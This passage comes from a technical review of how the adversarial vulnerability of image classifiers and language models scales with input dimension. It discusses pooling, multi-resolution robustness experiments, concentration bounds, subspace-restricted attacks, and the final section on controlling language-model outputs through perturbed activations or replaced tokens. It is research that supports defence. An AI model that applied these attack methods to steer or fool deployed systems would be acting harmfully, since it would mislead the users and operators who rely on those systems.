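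Suppose pooling reduces each channel to a single value. This makes the gradient's L2 norm 32 times smaller for a 32 by 32 image, which has 1,024 positions, and 256 times smaller for a 256 by 256 image, which has 65,536. Without pooling, the gradient's L1 norm would be about 55 for the smaller image and 443 for the larger. With pooling, it is about 1.7 for both (author's arithmetic), so it no longer grows with √d.

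This would not necessarily make a network "completely robust to adversarial examples", although Simon-Gabriel and colleagues write that it would. A gradient that doesn't depend on d can still be large enough to change labels, and robustness also depends on the score. If the averaged values are unrelated, they partly cancel, so the score may shrink along with the gradient. Copies of the same pixel are equal, so averaging them leaves the score unchanged while reducing the effect of attacks that push them in different directions (author's deduction). The same block averaging makes equally robust classifiers possible for digits of every size.

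The researchers tested the theorem on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, using convolutional networks with six blocks of 64 channels. Each block had a convolution, batch normalization and a ReLU. They compared three designs, which halved the width and height of the image after every second convolution by average pooling, max pooling or striding. All three ended with average pooling over the remaining positions. The researchers trained 20 networks of each design.

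The three designs had almost the same accuracy. Average pooling gave the most robust networks, but the improvement was smaller than predicted. Three layers that each average over four values should reduce the gradient's L2 norm by a factor of 8 compared with strides (author's arithmetic). But after training, the gradients of the average-pooling networks were about ten times larger than at initialization, which did not happen with strides.

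An increase of that size would cancel the predicted advantage, yet these networks were still more robust than the others. Either "about ten times" is a loose figure or average gradient size doesn't explain all the difference in robustness. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues don't establish what caused the increase. Batch normalization may have contributed, because averaging can reduce the spread of a channel's values, and the next normalization layer would then divide by a smaller standard deviation and enlarge the gradient again (author's suggestion).

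The test used only 32 by 32 images. It shows that average pooling improves robustness at that size, but it can't show whether pooling slows the growth with d after training.

### Does the growth depend on architecture?

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues state that "vulnerability does not depend on network topology". This is a sound conclusion about how vulnerability grows with the input dimension d in networks with random weights that satisfy their assumptions. Average pooling is an exception under their own theorem. The exception is significant because average pooling is common and can completely cancel the growth at initialization.

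Weight decay made vulnerability nearly independent of d in fully connected networks on copied digits. Weight decay is part of the training method rather than the architecture, so whether a trained network's vulnerability grows with √d can depend on how it was trained. Batch normalization changes how vulnerable a network is, but the digit experiments give little reason to think that it causes the growth.

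Galloway and colleagues conclude that there is "no inherent relationship" between input dimension d and vulnerability. This conclusion is justified for copied pixels, where an equally robust classifier exists at every size. For convolutional networks, it still needs to be tested by increasing weight decay with d on the enlarged CIFAR-10 images, with and without batch normalization. Photographs that gain real detail at higher resolution are a separate case, because weight decay strong enough to stop vulnerability from growing with d might also prevent the network from using that detail.

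## Photographs at several resolutions

The extra pixels in a larger photograph contain real detail, unlike copied pixels. Experiments on photographs suggest that this detail can help both the network and the attacker.

### Twelve classes from ImageNet

After testing enlarged CIFAR-10 images, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues turned to real photographs. They merged similar ImageNet classes into 12 broader ones, which gave them about 80,000 colour photographs of 256 by 256 pixels (d = 196,608). They shrank these photographs instead of enlarging them, but otherwise repeated the experiment.

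Vulnerability depended on the input dimension d in essentially the same way as before, so real detail did not protect these networks from the effect of a larger input. With adversarial training on copied pixels, networks with the same accuracy had about the same vulnerability at every size. On real photographs, however, PGD training gave much better combinations of accuracy and robustness at full resolution than on the shrunken versions.

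The block averaging that makes equally robust classifiers possible for copied digits also works for photographs, so full resolution can't be worse in principle. A network can average a large photograph down to a smaller size and then apply the classifier for that size. It has the same accuracy as that classifier and is at least as robust, whether the attack is limited by its change per pixel or by its MSE (author's derivation).

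When an image has been enlarged by copying pixels, training at the larger size can't do better than shrinking the input first. With full-resolution photographs it might, because shrinking them loses detail that enlarging can't restore. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that PGD training on photographs at full resolution did better than shrinking them first. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single set of photographs.

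### Three datasets at four sizes

In 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran a much larger experiment of the same kind. They shrank images from three collections to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side, so d ranged from 12,288 to 480,000:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes. The originals measure 3,456 by 4,608 pixels.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes, from originals of 512 by 512 pixels.
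- ResynthDB has 17,411 artificial images from ten image generators, such as Midjourney and Firefly. The originals measure 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and the network has to name the generator.

They built classifiers on four large pretrained networks, called backbones. MobileNetV3-Small, EfficientNetV2-Small and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The fourth, CLIP's image encoder, is a vision transformer that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. They left this encoder unchanged and trained a small classifier on its output.

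Each of the four backbones was trained in four ways: without a defence, with JPEG compression of every input, with a denoising network in front, and with adversarial training. Repeating this for four image sizes and three datasets gave 192 networks, each of which received images of only one size.

The attack followed the gradient in small L2 steps, with a practically unlimited budget, and stopped as soon as the predicted label changed. The researchers tuned it to find the smallest perturbation they could for each correctly classified image. Their main measure is the MSE that is enough to fool the network on 90% of those images. The table gives this MSE in millionths for selected networks. The author calculated the last column.

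| Images | Network | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 | Fall from 64 to 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Most robust at each size | 667 | 100 | 73.6 | 43.2 | 15-fold |
| Food | ResNet-50, adversarial training (most robust) | 316 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.8 | 5.6-fold |
| Food | ResNet-50, no defence | 13.5 | 4.86 | 2.08 | 1.72 | 7.8-fold |
| Food | MobileNet, no defence | 12.5 | 3.01 | 0.945 | 0.449 | 28-fold |
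| Food | CLIP, no defence | 3.99 | 2.01 | 1.11 | 0.612 | 6.5-fold |
| Generators | Most robust at each size | 71.1 | 37.5 | 6.48 | 3.08 | 23-fold |
| Generators | ResNet-50, no defence | 6.93 | 1.92 | 0.082 | 0.053 | 132-fold |
| Generators | MobileNet, adversarial training | 71.1 | 37.5 | 5.01 | 0.208 | 342-fold |
| Generators | EfficientNet, no defence | 6.36 | 3.52 | 2.27 | 0.758 | 8.4-fold |

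On the food photographs, the required MSE fell with each increase in resolution for all 16 combinations of backbone and defence. The generator images had two small exceptions, both with MobileNet. With JPEG compression, the required MSE rose from 18.3 to 19.9 millionths between 64 and 128 pixels, and without a defence it stayed at 0.081 from 256 to 400. The trend also held at success rates other than 90%.

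Some of the perturbations are far smaller than the rounding step of an 8-bit image file. An MSE of 0.053 millionths, for example, is a typical change of 0.06 levels per value. Fooling the most robust food network at 400 pixels per side took a typical change of about 1.9 levels, compared with 4.5 at 64 pixels (author's arithmetic). Only these larger changes would reliably survive being saved as an ordinary image.

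The row for seeds mixes two adversarially trained architectures. EfficientNet was the most robust at 64 pixels per side, and ResNet-50 was the most robust at the three larger sizes. The required MSE fell only 2.3-fold from 128 to 400 pixels, where the architecture stayed the same, so most of the 15-fold fall occurred between 64 and 128 pixels, where the architecture changed.

The averaging argument gives a benchmark for these figures. Adding a layer that averages evenly down to 64 by 64 in front of the adversarially trained ResNet-50 for small food photographs would produce a classifier for 400 by 400 photographs. Fooling this classifier should take an MSE of about 316 millionths, over five times as much as fooling the best network trained at 400 pixels. The same method would give a 15-fold advantage on the seeds and a 23-fold advantage on the generator images (author's derivation). It would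 also lower the clean accuracy to that of the small network. These estimates are slightly optimistic because the researchers shrank their images by bilinear interpolation rather than even averaging.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not determine whether the trend comes from high-dimensional geometry, the distribution of real images, or the properties of neural networks. The benchmark narrows the possible explanations, because if shrinking the input first would make a classifier several times more robust, then neither the geometry of the larger space nor the images themselves make the loss of robustness unavoidable. Training produced classifiers that were less robust than they could have been, though some of the difference may be a tradeoff for higher accuracy.

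### The predicted factor of 39

Under the square-root law, the gradient's L2 norm doesn't depend on d. If the correct class's lead in score doesn't depend on d either, the attacker needs a perturbation of the same L2 length at every image size, so the MSE should fall in proportion to 1/d. Going from 64 to 400 pixels per side should therefore reduce the MSE by a factor of (400/64)², or about 39.

If vulnerability instead grew in proportion to d, as in the 2014 argument, the required change per pixel would fall 39-fold and the MSE 1,526-fold; if d made no difference, both would stay the same (author's arithmetic).

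On the food photographs, all 16 factors were below the law's prediction of 39, ranging from 4.9 to 28. Undefended MobileNet came closest to the law. Its MSE fell by factors of 4.2, 3.2 and 2.1 at successive steps, against predictions of 4, 4 and 2.4. The most robust network's MSE fell by a factor of 5.6, which means its required change per pixel fell by a factor of 2.4 instead of the predicted 6.25.

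The undefended networks for seeds were also below the prediction. The figures for each of the four networks varied by about tenfold at most across the image sizes, and those for ResNet-50 by only 2.5-fold.

The generator images gave a different result, which depended strongly on the backbone. Of the eight MobileNet and ResNet-50 networks, one matched the predicted factor and seven exceeded it, with falls of 50- to 342-fold. All eight EfficientNet and CLIP networks were below it, with falls of 6- to 26-fold. A law that depends only on d can't explain this spread.

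Whether networks become more vulnerable at higher resolution depends on the choice of budget, as it did in theory. Between 64 and 400 pixels per side, a fall of less than 39-fold in MSE means that the required L2 length increased. Judged by the L2 length that fools 90% of images, every food network was harder to fool at 400 pixels than at 64. This length rose from 2.0 to 5.2 for the most robust food network and from 0.39 to 0.46 for undefended MobileNet. For undefended ResNet-50 on the generator images, it fell from 0.29 to 0.16, so that network became more vulnerable by either measure (author's arithmetic).

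Average pooling is a good reason to expect factors below 39. All three convolutional backbones average over the whole remaining image just before the final layer. ResNet-50 averages over 4 positions for a 64-pixel image and 169 for a 400-pixel one. In a network with random weights, this pooling would largely cancel the growth with d. The prediction of 39 comes from a theorem that excludes average pooling, so the experiment isn't a clean test of it (author's observation). Factors well above 39 are harder to explain, because pooling should lower the factor.

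### The effect of fine detail

The three tasks use the same values of d and the same backbones, so comparing them helps to separate the effect of dimension from that of detail. At 64 pixels per side, undefended ResNet-50 was about equally fragile on food and generator images, with required MSEs of 13.5 and 6.93 millionths. At 400 pixels, the required MSEs were 1.72 and 0.053 millionths, so the ratio between the tasks grew from 2 to 33 (author's arithmetic). Since d increased by the same amount in both tasks, something about the images or the task must have caused this change.

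A likely cause is the kind of detail that larger images preserve. To recognize a dish, a network can use shapes and colours that remain when the image is shrunk. Image generators leave much subtler traces, many of which are lost when a 1,024-pixel image is reduced to 64 pixels. A network trained on larger images can learn these traces, but if a trace changes each pixel by only a fraction of an intensity level, a perturbation of about the same size can hide or imitate it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues similarly suggest that dimension may have a stronger effect when the classifier relies on weaker cues.

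This resembles the weak features of Ribeiro and Schön, where each added input carried less signal. It also explains how vulnerability can grow faster than the square-root law predicts. The law assumes a constant ratio between the correct class's lead and the gradient. If a network relies on fainter cues at higher resolution, the gradient along those cues must grow for the network to respond to them (author's explanation).

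The results of adversarial training fit the same account. On the food photographs, it raised the MSE needed to fool ResNet-50 by a factor of 23 at 64 pixels per side and 33 at 400. For the other three backbones, the benefit also stayed about the same or grew. On the generator images, the benefit fell from 7.4-fold to 4.2-fold for ResNet-50 and from 9.5-fold to 2.6-fold for MobileNet (author's arithmetic). Adversarial training can teach a network to rely on the robust part of the extra detail only if there is one. ImageNet photographs are more like the food photographs than the generator images in this respect, which may be why Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that full resolution helped.

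The researchers could test whether dimension or detail is the main cause by shrinking each image to 64 by 64, enlarging it again to 400 by 400, and training another set of networks on the results. These images would have the same d as the sharp 400 by 400 images but only the detail of the 64 by 64 ones. Dimension would be the main cause if the new networks were nearly as easy to fool as those trained on sharp images, and detail would be if they were much harder to fool (author's suggestion).

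### Other differences between the sizes

Besides dimension and detail, several features of the networks changed with resolution or depended on it.

The convolutional backbones started from the same ImageNet weights at every image size. Their filters cover a fixed number of pixels, so at 400 pixels per side each filter covers a piece of the scene about a sixth as wide as at 64. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had widened their filters on the enlarged CIFAR-10 images to prevent this. Pretrained filters also work best on objects of roughly the same size as those in the pretraining images. Fine-tuning can correct some of the mismatch, but seeds have only 240 training photographs per class, which is not many for this purpose.

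CLIP has a different problem, because its encoder always receives 224 by 224 pixels. The researchers enlarged the 64- and 128-pixel images to that size and shrank the others. If an attacker changes the resized image, d is 150,528 in every case, and any trend must come from the amount of detail in the image. If the attacker changes a 64-pixel image before resizing, they control only 12,288 directions of the encoder's input. Control becomes complete at about 224 pixels. If the gradient is spread evenly over all directions, the required MSE should fall by a factor of (224/64)², or about 12, between 64 and 224 pixels, then stay roughly constant (author's derivation).

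CLIP's figure kept falling between 256 and 400 pixels per side, by a factor of 1.8 on food and 2.6 on the generator images. Neither the attacker's control nor the detail that reaches the encoder should change much over that range. The CLIP results are therefore weak evidence about input dimension, even though they follow the same trend as the other results.

Adversarial training may not have been equally strong at every image size. During training, the attack took at most 200 steps of size 0.01. If the step size is an L2 length, as is usual, the perturbation could never be longer than 2. Spread evenly, this allows 4.6 levels per value at 64 pixels but only 0.74 at 400 (author's arithmetic). Networks for large images would then have trained against attacks that were weaker per pixel. Many training perturbations probably never reached the limit, because the attack stopped as soon as the label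 changed. The possible difference in attack strength still makes the trend among adversarially trained networks hard to interpret, though it can't explain the trend in undefended networks.

The 2019 test on ImageNet photographs used several strengths of adversarial training at each image size and compared the resulting combinations of accuracy and vulnerability. The 2026 study used one training recipe for all sizes and measured the smallest successful perturbation. The 2019 approach is a fairer test of whether higher resolution helps a defended network. The two results are compatible because a fixed recipe can produce a more fragile network at higher resolution even when a better choice of training strength would produce a more robust one.

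Clean accuracy was also typically lower for small images, but this should have only a small effect on the main measure, which counts only images that a network classified correctly before the attack. At higher resolution that group gains images that were previously too hard, which are probably also the easiest to fool. Suppose a network gets 70 of 100 images right at the small size and 85 at the large one, and the 15 new images are the easiest to fool. Fooling 90% of the 85 then means fooling those 15 and about 62 of the original 70. The threshold therefore moves from the 90th to the 88th percentile of the original group, which couldn't plausibly produce a 6-fold fall in MSE (author's arithmetic).

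Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also plotted the share of all images that a network misclassified under attack, including those it misclassified without one. By this measure, networks for larger images could be the better choice at the smallest perturbations, because they made fewer errors without an attack. This advantage disappeared as the perturbations grew.

In the dogs-and-churches experiment of Haldar and colleagues, vulnerability rose with image size even though accuracy was 99% at every size, so the trend doesn't require differences in accuracy. That experiment used attacks with an L-infinity budget, whereas the 2026 study used only L2 attacks. The agreement between them is helpful because a faint change to every pixel and a strong change to a few pixels can have the same MSE, though a person might notice the second much sooner.

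### Current vision models

CLIP's encoder was the only vision transformer among the four backbones. Comparisons of released models include many more transformers, but the models differ in almost everything else as well as resolution. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image classifiers on ImageNet, including several CLIP models and other transformers. They used each model's standard preprocessing, so the number of pixels varied along with the architecture, training images and model size.

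They also used different attacks, covering images with semi-transparent geometric masks, inserting objects, adding noise or blur, or replacing photographs with drawings and other artistic versions. The attacker couldn't see the model's weights or gradients and had no limit on the size of the change. The first-order rule doesn't apply to these attacks because it covers only the combined effect of tiny changes to every pixel, chosen by following the gradient.

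Under these conditions, larger models resisted attacks better. Zimmerli and colleagues fitted the share of successful attacks to the logarithm of model size and found that it fell by 13.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. A tenfold increase in training images was associated with a fall of only 3.2 points, in a fit that didn't separate the effect of training images from that of model size. The best model was the largest version of DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. On average, 10.3% of attacks on it succeeded. The success rate was 16.8% for a 384-pixel version of Swin V2, a transformer trained on far fewer images than most of its competitors.

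That version also had an updated architecture and extra training data compared with the earlier Swin model in the same test, so its result doesn't show that more pixels protect a transformer. Nor do these results show that the models have escaped the effect of input dimension, because a network can cope well with masks and drawings and still fail when every pixel changes by a tenth of a level. CLIP models, for example, learn from enormous collections of images, yet undefended CLIP was the most fragile of the four undefended backbones that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested on food photographs at 64 pixels per side.

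A controlled test would involve training a transformer from scratch at each resolution, with the same architecture, training images and number of training steps. A transformer divides its input into small squares called patches. Keeping each patch at 16 by 16 pixels gives a larger image more patches, while keeping the number of patches fixed makes each patch larger and gives each neuron in the first layer more inputs. These are different ways to raise d, and the square-root law's reasoning about weight sizes applies most directly to the second (author's observation).

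### How concentrated image classes are

High-dimensional geometry could explain the trend if photographs were spread widely through the space of possible images, as the bound of Shafahi and colleagues requires. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore measured how concentrated each class is. They used a condition from Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), under which most of a class lies in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the input dimension d grows.

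They first found the principal components of a class, the perpendicular directions along which its images vary most, next most, and so on. They then drew the smallest box with sides along those directions that contains the images. If the box has volume V, the measure of concentration is λ = −ln(V)/d. The sides of the box then have a typical length of e^(−λ), compared with 1 for the whole cube.

A class needs more images than dimensions, or the box is flat in some direction and has no volume. The researchers therefore used smaller images, from 32 to 96 pixels per side, and produced at least 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. The table gives the average λ over the classes of each dataset. The author calculated the last column.

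| Images | 32 | 48 | 64 | 96 | Typical side of the box at 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 | 0.05 |
| Food | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 | 0.10 |
| Generators | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 | 0.07 |

The volume would shrink exponentially with d even if λ were constant, and here λ increased. Boxes around whole datasets showed the same pattern, with somewhat lower values. Every kind of photograph in the study thus occupies a tiny part of the cube.

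The data-based bound therefore can't explain why real classifiers fail on these images, because it doesn't rule out a perfectly robust classifier at the budget of any realistic attack. A class this concentrated has a maximum density of at least e^(λd), so the bound is informative only when the MSE is greater than about λ/π. For seeds at 64 pixels per side, that threshold is 0.58, equivalent to changing every pixel by about three quarters of the full brightness range. The most robust seed classifier at that size failed at an MSE of 0.00067, nearly 900 times less (author's arithmetic).

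Part of the increase in λ is probably an artefact. With about 30,000 images in 27,648 dimensions, a sample always understates the variance in its least variable directions. For independent, normally distributed data, this alone would raise λ by about 0.37 between 32 and 96 pixels per side (author's arithmetic), compared with measured increases of 1.4 to 2.1. The true artefact may be larger, because a hundred altered versions of one seed photograph aren't independent. It is therefore less certain that concentration grows with resolution than that it is strong. The 32-pixel images support the latter claim, and there are nearly ten times as many of them as dimensions.

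Concentration doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could each fill a tiny volume and still lie next to each other. A guarantee would also require a gap between the classes, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider generally intractable to check for real photographs.

### Choosing the wrong label

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the bound to targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong label instead of any wrong label. If every class fills at least a fixed share V₀ of the cube, an attacker can reach any chosen class within an L2 distance about √(ln(1/V₀)/π) greater than the untargeted bound. For 15 classes of equal volume, the extra distance is about 0.93 at any d (author's arithmetic). At a constant MSE, the untargeted distance grows as √d, so the extra distance approaches zero relative to it as d increases.

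The theorem still depends on the maximum density of a class, so it is as uninformative for real photographs as the original bound. Its premise about distances also doesn't match the experiment, because the perturbations that fooled the networks had L2 lengths of roughly 0.2 to 5, and an extra 0.93 is not always negligible at those lengths (author's observation).

The researchers attacked the most robust network at each size. They compared the MSE needed for a 90% success rate when the attack aimed for a chosen label, averaged over all target classes, with the MSE needed when any wrong label would do.

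| Images | Targeted divided by untargeted MSE, 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 3.8 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Food | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Generators | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.9 |

Choosing the label therefore requires surprisingly little extra change to the image, since a ratio of 4 in MSE only doubles the change per pixel. For the hardest target class, the ratio was between 3.0 and 6.5. Targeted attacks also became easier as resolution increased on all three datasets. On food, for example, the average MSE they needed fell 7.5-fold from 64 to 400 pixels per side.

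The claim that the extra error vanishes has less support. The ratio fell fairly steadily on food and seeds, but on the generator images it was higher at 400 pixels than at 64. The researchers warn that perturbations on those images are small enough for numerical error to matter. They also point out that the absolute difference between the two MSEs shrank with resolution, but this would happen even at a constant ratio because both MSEs were falling.

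## Attacks restricted to part of the input

Experiments at several resolutions need a different network for each size, so a trend with d may come from the retraining or from the added detail. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, avoided both problems. They kept the network and its images fixed and let the attacker change only some of the input dimensions. (This is not the same as data that fill only part of the input space, where the attacker can still move in every direction.)

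The restriction also occurs in practice. For example, if a system combines several sensors, an attacker may be able to tamper with only one.

### The rule for a linear score

The attacker can perturb the input only within a subspace V of dimension k. In the simplest case, the attacker can change k randomly chosen input values but not the other d − k. By the first-order rule, the largest shift in a linear score is then ε times the dual norm, Lq, of the weights on the k values the attacker can change.

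The q-th power of an Lq norm is a sum with one term, |wᵢ|^q, for each weight. A random choice of k weights out of d contains on average k/d of that sum. Taking the q-th root gives a shift of about

ε × (k/d)^(1/q) × (Lq norm of all the weights).

The attacker's access affects neither the norm of all the weights nor the score that the shift must overcome, so the success rate depends on ε and k only through the product ε × (k/d)^(1/q).

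Suppose the attacker can change only a quarter of the coordinates. Under an L-infinity budget, q is 1, so the shift falls to a quarter and the attacker needs four times the budget to restore it. Under an L2 budget, q is 2, so the shift falls only to a half. For example, with 16 weights of size 1 and ε = 0.1, restricting the attacker to four values reduces the L-infinity shift from 1.6 to 0.4 and the L2 shift from 0.4 to 0.2. The L2 attacker loses less because the whole budget can go into the remaining values, each of which then changes twice as much.

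The L2 case agrees with the 2016 theorem on random subspaces, which Godfrey and colleagues extend to other norms and to success rates.

The rule holds only if the weights are spread over many inputs. If a classifier uses a single pixel, a random quarter of the coordinates includes that pixel only a quarter of the time, so the attacker can change at most a quarter of the labels, however large the budget (author's example).

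### Tests on three image classifiers

Godfrey and colleagues tested the rule on three ordinarily trained networks.

| Images | d | Network | Clean accuracy | Budgets × subspace sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | Small convolutional network | 98.95% | 32 × 32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | ResNet9 | 91.72% | 32 × 32 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | ResNet50 | 72.84% | 8 × 8 |

They chose a new random set of input values for each image and ran 16 steps of PGD on those values alone. For MNIST with an L2 budget, they also tried subspaces spanned by random perpendicular directions, each mixing many pixels, and got similar results.

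Attacks restricted to smaller subspaces needed a larger budget ε to reach the same success rate. Multiplying ε by k/d for L-infinity attacks, or by √(k/d) for L2 attacks, made each network's curves of success rate against ε almost coincide across the subspace dimensions k.

The researchers judged this fit by eye and give no measure of error. They also counted images that the network misclassified without an attack, so every ImageNet curve starts near 27%, and the curves would agree at that end under any rule. Only the rise from there to the top tests the rule. This is still a fairly demanding test, because at k/d = 1% the rule requires a hundredfold correction for L-infinity and a tenfold one for L2, so the wrong exponent would leave the curves far apart (author's arithmetic).

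With some standard step sizes, the attack's perturbations never reached the edge of the budget, so the effective ε was smaller than the stated one. Godfrey and colleagues therefore set the step size based on the budget and the number of steps, with a small adjustment for k under L-infinity.

They also report that success drops significantly only when fewer than about 10% of the dimensions are open to the attacker. The rule does not imply a threshold at 10%. The figure probably reflects the budgets they tried, since an attacker with a large budget can lose most of the shift and still change most labels (author's observation).

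### Why an L1 budget behaves differently

For an L1 budget, q is infinite and 1/q is zero, so the formula predicts that k makes no difference. This is only approximately right, because an L1 attack relies on the largest open weight, which is usually a little smaller than the largest of all d weights.

Godfrey and colleagues estimated the difference by treating the weights as independent draws from a normal distribution. The table applies their estimate to an MNIST digit and shows the share of the full shift that remains (author's arithmetic).

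| Open values, of 784 | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 | 25% | 50% | 87% |
| 8 | 1% | 10% | 48% |

On MNIST, the L1 curves for large subspaces nearly coincided without any correction, as the formula predicts. The estimate improved the match for the smallest subspaces but overcorrected for somewhat larger ones.

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the success rate fell at the largest L1 budgets. A larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the search must have failed there. The researchers also tried a version of the attack that changes only the value with the largest gradient at each step. It failed on ImageNet, probably because 16 steps can change at most 16 of the 150,528 values. The L1 results are therefore weak evidence about large images.

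### Limited access is not the same as a smaller input

The close fit for L-infinity and L2 is good evidence that the effects of small changes add up across dimensions in trained networks much as they do in a linear model. Godfrey and colleagues go further and suggest that an attack restricted to k dimensions is effectively equivalent to an unrestricted attack on data with k dimensions. Their experiments don't support this, because they never changed the network.

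In a neuron with d = 3,072 inputs and weights of size 1/√d, a sign perturbation of size ε shifts the output by 55ε if it can change every input and by 14ε if it can change only 768. A neuron built for 768 inputs would have larger weights, so its output would shift by 28ε. For the smallest-norm classifier on copied pixels, the shift would be the same at both sizes (author's arithmetic). In each case, the weights of a finished network are fixed, so the shift grows linearly with k, the number of inputs the attacker can change. This growth doesn't show how weights change when a network is built for larger inputs.

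The rule also assumes a random subspace, and an attacker who can choose the subspace does better. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) studies this case, including attacks that use one direction for many images. With a linear score and an L2 budget, a single direction along the weights gives the full shift. If the weights are normally distributed, attacking the quarter of the inputs with the largest weights in magnitude gives 52% of the full L-infinity shift and 85% of the full L2 shift, compared with 25% and 50% for a random quarter (author's arithmetic). For the system with several sensors, the rule is therefore reliable only if the network depends on the exposed sensor about as much as on the others.

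### Control over the output of a language model

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each into an activation vector. It predicts the next token, adds it to the text and repeats. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) measures how many output tokens an attacker can control exactly by changing the vectors at some positions in the text. An image classifier has a fixed number of labels, but a language model's output can be a sequence of any length, so both the input and output dimensions can vary while the model stays the same.

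Let T be the number of tokens at which the success rate falls to one half. Fort found that

T = κ × f × a / n,

where a is the number of positions changed, f is the fraction of each vector's values open to change, and n is the number of different texts on which the same change must work. The constant κ is the number of tokens that one position controls. For a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, 12 combinations of a, f and n fell along a single line. Half the values at two positions gave as much control as all the values at one.

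Fort compared models by how many input bits the attacker needs for each output bit. The smallest Pythia model has vectors of 512 numbers with 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits per position. From one position, the attacker could control 24.2 output tokens. Each token carries 15.6 bits because the vocabulary has 50,304 entries, so the output is 378 bits and the ratio is 21.7 input bits per output bit.

| Model | Parameters | Vector length | Tokens controlled per position (κ) | Input bits per output bit |
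|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia | 160 million | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| TinyStories | 33 million | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |

Fort emphasizes how little the ratio varies. Among the Pythia models, it stays between 15 and 25 while the number of parameters grows 40-fold. Across all eight models, however, it ranges from 15 to 49. Vector length clearly matters, but it isn't the only influence, since the three models with vectors of length 2,048 differ threefold in κ.

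Fort also attacked the smallest model by replacing whole tokens. Determining one output token took about eight replacements, so replacing one token gave about 200 times less control than changing one vector. The two methods were much closer per bit, since controlling one output bit took 8.3 input bits with tokens and 21.7 with vectors. Fort's search chose one replacement at a time, so a better search might lower the figure for tokens and widen this gap (author's observation).

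### Mismatched input and output dimensions

Fort interprets these results as support for a geometric explanation of adversarial examples. A CIFAR-10 image contains 24,576 bits, while a choice among ten labels takes 3.3 bits. With so many more input dimensions than output dimensions, regions of every class can easily border one another, so most images have another class nearby. As the output grows relative to the part of the input under attack, the attacker should eventually lose control of it. The language models show such a limit, which grows in proportion to the number of dimensions the attacker can change.

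However, Fort put no limit on the size of the changes, and he lists size-limited perturbations as future work. With unlimited changes, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. The experiment therefore measures how many outputs an attacker can reach, but not how much the input must change to reach them.

The linear growth in Fort's results also has a different origin from that in Godfrey and colleagues' experiments. Under a fixed L-infinity budget, each extra dimension adds a little to the shift. Without a budget, each extra dimension adds a free variable, and k free variables can typically satisfy about k independent conditions if their values can be arbitrarily large (author's comparison). Fort's results are good evidence about capacity but only indirect evidence about small perturbations.

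### Measurements since 2025

Fort's results can be compared with later work on text compression. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained an extra input vector for each text so that an unchanged language model would reproduce the text. On random words, one vector added 61, 77 and 144 correct tokens for the Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Fort's figures are 36, 70 and 128. The figures agree well for the two larger models, given that the studies used different success criteria and that random words are somewhat easier than random tokens. In both studies, the 2.8-billion-parameter model allowed less control than the 1.4-billion one, despite its longer vectors.

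Kuratov and colleagues found that the number of tokens a model could reproduce also grew almost linearly with the number of vectors. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 512 tokens from one vector and 7,168 from 16, slightly less than the 8,192 that exact proportionality would give. But the ratio of input to output bits varied between model families. On random words it was about 6.5 for Llama-3.2-1B and 14.5 for the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model (author's arithmetic). Both models have vectors of length 2,048, so the difference must come from how they were built and trained.

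In these measurements, the model receives the correct earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025) reports that learned vectors can also make an unchanged model produce many correct tokens in a single pass, so the control doesn't depend on receiving the earlier tokens.

Kuratov and colleagues counted a text as reproduced at 99% accuracy, but this threshold is too lenient. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found in *Progressive Cramming* that the remaining errors tend to fall on the first two tokens and disrupt the text generated after them. With 1,568 tokens in one vector, Llama-3.1-8B got 99.96% of tokens right when it received the correct earlier text, but only 40% on average when it generated freely. Tarasov and colleagues instead added tokens one at a time and required perfect reproduction, which gave averages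 of 1,438 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B and 430 for the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model.

The Pythia figure is well above the 160 tokens that Kuratov and colleagues found on the same collection of books, even though they used the weaker criterion. Much of the increase must come from a better search, so measured capacities are lower limits, and Fort's ratios may overstate the number of input bits an attacker needs (author's deduction). Tarasov and colleagues also cut models down to their first few layers and briefly retrained them. Capacity rose with the number of layers they kept, so it doesn't depend on input dimension alone.

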